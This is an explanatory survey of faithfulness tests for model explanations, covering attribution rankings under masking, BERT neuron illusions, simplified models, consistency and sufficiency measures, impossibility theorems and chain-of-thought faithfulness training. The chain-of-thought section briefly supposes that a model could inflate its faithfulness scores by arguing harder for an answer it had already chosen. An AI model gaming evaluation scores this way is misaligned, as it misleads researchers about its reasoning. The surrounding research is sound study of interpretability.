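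| Dataset | Model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | BiLSTM | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
| Sentence pairs | RoBERTa | not tested | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Full film reviews | BiLSTM | 29.8% | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| Full film reviews | RoBERTa | not tested | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| Third puzzle set | BiLSTM | 77.7% | 73.0% | 53.9% | 25.9% |
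| Third puzzle set | RoBERTa | not tested | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

On sentence pairs, integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa and the worst for the BiLSTM. Its rank also varied between datasets for the same model, since for RoBERTa it was best on full film reviews but worst on all three puzzle sets. Integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and people usually justify this by saying it is more faithful. Madsen and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend any of the four methods in general, and that developers have to measure faithfulness for their own task and model. Bastings and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with planted markers.

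The test itself may cause some of these differences. RoBERTa's accuracy on the third puzzle set varied a lot between training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the score of −27.9% runs from about −77% to −10%. Masking also seemed to leak the label on this set, which can make a method look less faithful than it is. The reversal on sentence pairs is much better supported, with intervals of about −19% to −9% for the BiLSTM and 56% to 58% for RoBERTa.

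A verdict may not hold for all of a method's word ranking. Masking the first 10% or 20% of words in the ranking tended to cause the largest drops in performance, so the methods seem better at finding the most important words than at ordering the rest.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

An explanation can also change with the data even when the model stays the same. To interpret a neuron, researchers often run many sentences through the network and look for a pattern in the ones that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in BERT's final layer. In a dataset of questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described someone taking out an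 object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset suggested a different, clear meaning for the same neuron.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. So a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a special function.

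Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten that score highest in almost any direction are likely to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top sentences lie in different places for different datasets. Suppose a neuron responded only to sentence length. The longest questions on Quora might quote song lyrics, and the longest sentences on Wikipedia might begin with dates. "Song lyrics" would then correctly describe the top Quora questions but not what the neuron responds to.

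Some meanings did carry over. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9%, which is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers therefore advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

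### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Testing an explanation on several datasets is not enough if they all resemble the data researchers built it on. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied the common practice of explaining a network by replacing part of it with something simpler and interpreting the simpler version. They trained small transformers to predict which type of bracket closes next in sequences of nested brackets. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep.

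To choose the right closing bracket, the model's second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open by comparing lists of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to the few dimensions along which they varied most. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have expected the original to fail.

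A different simplification had the opposite fault. It made the model give all its attention to the bracket with the highest score instead of spreading it over several. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handled deeper nesting.

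Friedman and colleagues think the compressed version kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Coarse information may be enough for easy sequences. For example, knowing that a bracket's depth is odd is enough to identify it if only one open bracket has an odd depth, but not if brackets are open at depths 1, 3 and 5.

They found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one component that seemed to do this copying, simplification reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. But they found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar data doesn't always expose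 a bad simplification. These models were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help. But Friedman and colleagues warn that compression would still discard a feature that accounts for little of the variation in the network's activity, even if that feature matters for unfamiliar inputs.

### Measuring faithfulness for a stated population

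Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, made the data part of the definition. Their two measures depend on the population of inputs on which people will use the explanations. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for input x:

consistency at x = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ that gets the same explanation as x

sufficiency at x = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random x′ to which x's explanation applies

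The overall score is the average over the population. (This sufficiency is different from the ERASER score of the same name.)

Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Among a safari company's photographs, the model might give that label to 98 of every 100 that contain a zebra, so the sufficiency is 0.98. Among photographs taken in a European city, most zebras would be in zoos, and the model might label only 30 of every 100 zebra photographs "savannah". The sufficiency would then be 0.30, although the model and the explanation are the same.

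Dasgupta and colleagues showed this effect on the Adult dataset, which contains census records labelled by whether a person earns more than $50,000. They divided the test records at random into two populations, one with relatively more high earners than the other. Anchors, which explains a prediction with a rule such as "education at or below a certain level", had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), while SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). Both populations were tested on the same model, so changing the mix of people was enough to change which method looked best.

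High consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness. Consistency measures how well someone could work out the prediction from the explanation, so a method that encoded the prediction in its choice of punctuation marks would get a perfect score. A sufficiency test would detect this, because "contains a comma", given as the explanation for a positive review, also applies to many negative reviews.

### How many inputs the tester needs

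If the score depends on the population, the tester has to measure it again for each new one. The inputs don't need correct labels, since the tester only compares the model's predictions with each other, but there have to be enough of them. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate consistency from n inputs as

(1/n) × the sum, over inputs, of (number with the same explanation and prediction − 1) / (number with the same explanation − 1)

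Each count includes the input itself. An input with a unique explanation adds zero, because the tester has nothing to compare it with. Suppose a tester has four photographs. Three have the explanation "contains a zebra", and the model labels two of them "savannah" and one "zoo". The fourth has the explanation "contains a cactus". The four terms are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the estimate is their average, 0.25.

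The expected squared error of the estimate is at most

4/n + (the sum, over explanations π, of p(π) × e^(−(n − 1)·p(π)))²

where p(π) is the share of inputs that get explanation π. If there are K equally common explanations, the part in brackets becomes e^(−(n − 1)/K), which mainly reflects explanations that the tester has seen only once. With K = 2,048, it takes about 4,700 inputs to bring this down to 0.1. That is close to what happened in an experiment with a decision tree that had 2,048 possible explanations and a true consistency of 1. The estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues also give a guarantee that doesn't assume the explanations are equally common, but for a typical error of 0.1 it would require about 14 million inputs.

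If every explanation is different, no number of inputs is enough to estimate consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can look identical on any finite sample when one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. Lists of precise attribution scores rarely repeat, so they come close to this case. SHAP's scores add up to the model's output, apart from a constant, so its true consistency is perfect, yet its estimated consistency on the census data was 0.02. Rounding the scores raised the estimate to as much as 0.95, while keeping only their order raised it to 0.15. The tester's choice of rounding therefore affected the result more than the choice between SHAP and Anchors did in the experiment with two populations.

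### What the impossibility results rule out

Two theoretical results suggest that no single attribution method will be right everywhere. One is the "no free lunch" theorem that Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proved in 2022. Many attribution methods in effect fit a simple model to the real one over some neighbourhood of inputs. If the simple model can't match the real one everywhere, a good fit in one neighbourhood means a poor fit in another. For example, the line 2x − 1 approximates x² well near x = 1, but at x = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9. A method can still be the best choice for a particular neighbourhood, so the theorem is a reason to state which neighbourhood an explanation covers.

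*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, the scores from complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than guessing at showing how the output responds to a change in a feature. Three models with one feature show why, each with an input of 5 and a baseline of 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0.

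| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Score | Gradient at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Models A and B both have a score of 2, but raising the feature from 5 to 6 raises A's output and lowers B's. A user who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart. If she answers "it will fall" with probability r and otherwise "it will rise", she is right about A with probability 1 − r and about B with probability r. These add up to 1 for any r, as they would if she ignored the score. Model C has a score of 0, although its output is changing as fast as B's. The paper cites a study that analysed clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

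The theorem holds only if the class of models can bend in the way that B does, as ordinary neural networks can, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, or to gradients, which correctly describe the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, the paper recommends running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

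The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a particular trained network might behave well. The paper therefore reports failures on average as well, in theory for a family of simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. But it doesn't show that the scores divide the output among the features incorrectly, which is a different claim. Success on linear models is very weak evidence of success on networks, because the problem the theorem describes can't arise in a linear model.

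### Whether improving one score improves the others

If several scores measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests this for chains of thought with a procedure called FaithMATE. The model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers use one score to pick the most and least faithful. They then train the model either to prefer the best chain to the worst or to imitate the best, and measure the effect on all the scores.

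The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Each number is the average fall in the model's confidence in its answer after the tester alters the reasoning. A larger fall is better, except for paraphrasing, where the best result is 0.

| Trained to improve | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing (0 is best) |
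|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on filler tokens raised the early answering score more than training on early answering itself did. Training on adding mistakes nearly doubled its own score but lowered the paraphrasing score. Paraphrasing scores also fell in 8 of 12 comparisons across all the models and datasets. The researchers suggest the scores conflict because a model does well on paraphrasing by staying the same when the text changes, and on the others by reacting to the change.

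Training on one of these four scores improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If training had no consistent effect, about 36 of each 72 would improve by chance. Training on the unlearning test, which makes the model forget a reasoning step, transferred more reliably, improving scores based on the text in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions.

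These gains don't establish that the models became more faithful, since nobody has validated the scores. When the researchers read the chains of thought, they found that gains that appeared in several scores came mostly from reasoning that better matched the final answer. A model could achieve this by arguing more forcefully for an answer it had already chosen. Its confidence would then fall further when the tester removed the argument, which would improve its scores on both the early answering and filler token tests. Sun, whose 2026 thesis includes the study, concludes that no single score is enough for every task.

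### Grading instead of passing or failing

Despite these problems, faithfulness tests could still be useful if they graded faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose. They thought it unproductive to keep finding counterexamples to one explanation method after another, and wanted a way to say that a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. A method might, for instance, be faithful enough on film reviews but not on question answering.

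This proposal fits the evidence well, and it applies to failed tests as well as passed ones. Integrated gradients did worse than random masking for the BiLSTM on sentence pairs, but that is no reason to reject the method for RoBERTa on the same data. Results from other models can still help a developer decide which method to try first.

An average score can hide poor results on the inputs that matter most. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the effect of a change for 98% of ordinary loan applications but only 50% of unusual ones, which make up a tenth of the total. The overall figure is 93%, even though the explanation is no better than chance for unusual applications. Reporting the groups separately solves this only if someone can tell which group a new applicant belongs to.

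The tester also has to choose the groups before seeing the results. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing in any one group, it has a 64% chance of passing in at least one of 20 independent groups. A report that mentioned only that group would look like a careful, limited claim.

### What a limited claim should state

The result for RoBERTa on sentence pairs can be stated in full: "Across five training runs of RoBERTa-base on SNLI, integrated gradients had an average RACU of 56.7% under Recursive ROAR, compared with random masking, with a 95% confidence interval of 55.6% to 57.7%." This is much less impressive than "integrated gradients is faithful", but another researcher could check it. A claim of this kind needs five things:

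- The exact version of the model, and whether the result is for one trained model or an average over several. Once a developer updates the model, the old result is only a prediction about the new one.
- The data, including how the tester selected it. A result from correctly classified inputs doesn't cover the model's mistakes.
- The score and its settings, such as how many words the tester masked at each step or how coarsely they rounded the attributions.
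- The baseline, which can mean two things. One is the comparison, such as a random ranking, and the other is the value that replaces a removed feature. The claim should give both.
- The uncertainty. If an explanation passes on 190 of 200 randomly chosen inputs, the pass rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. That interval covers only the population from which the tester drew the inputs, so it doesn't allow for a change in the data.
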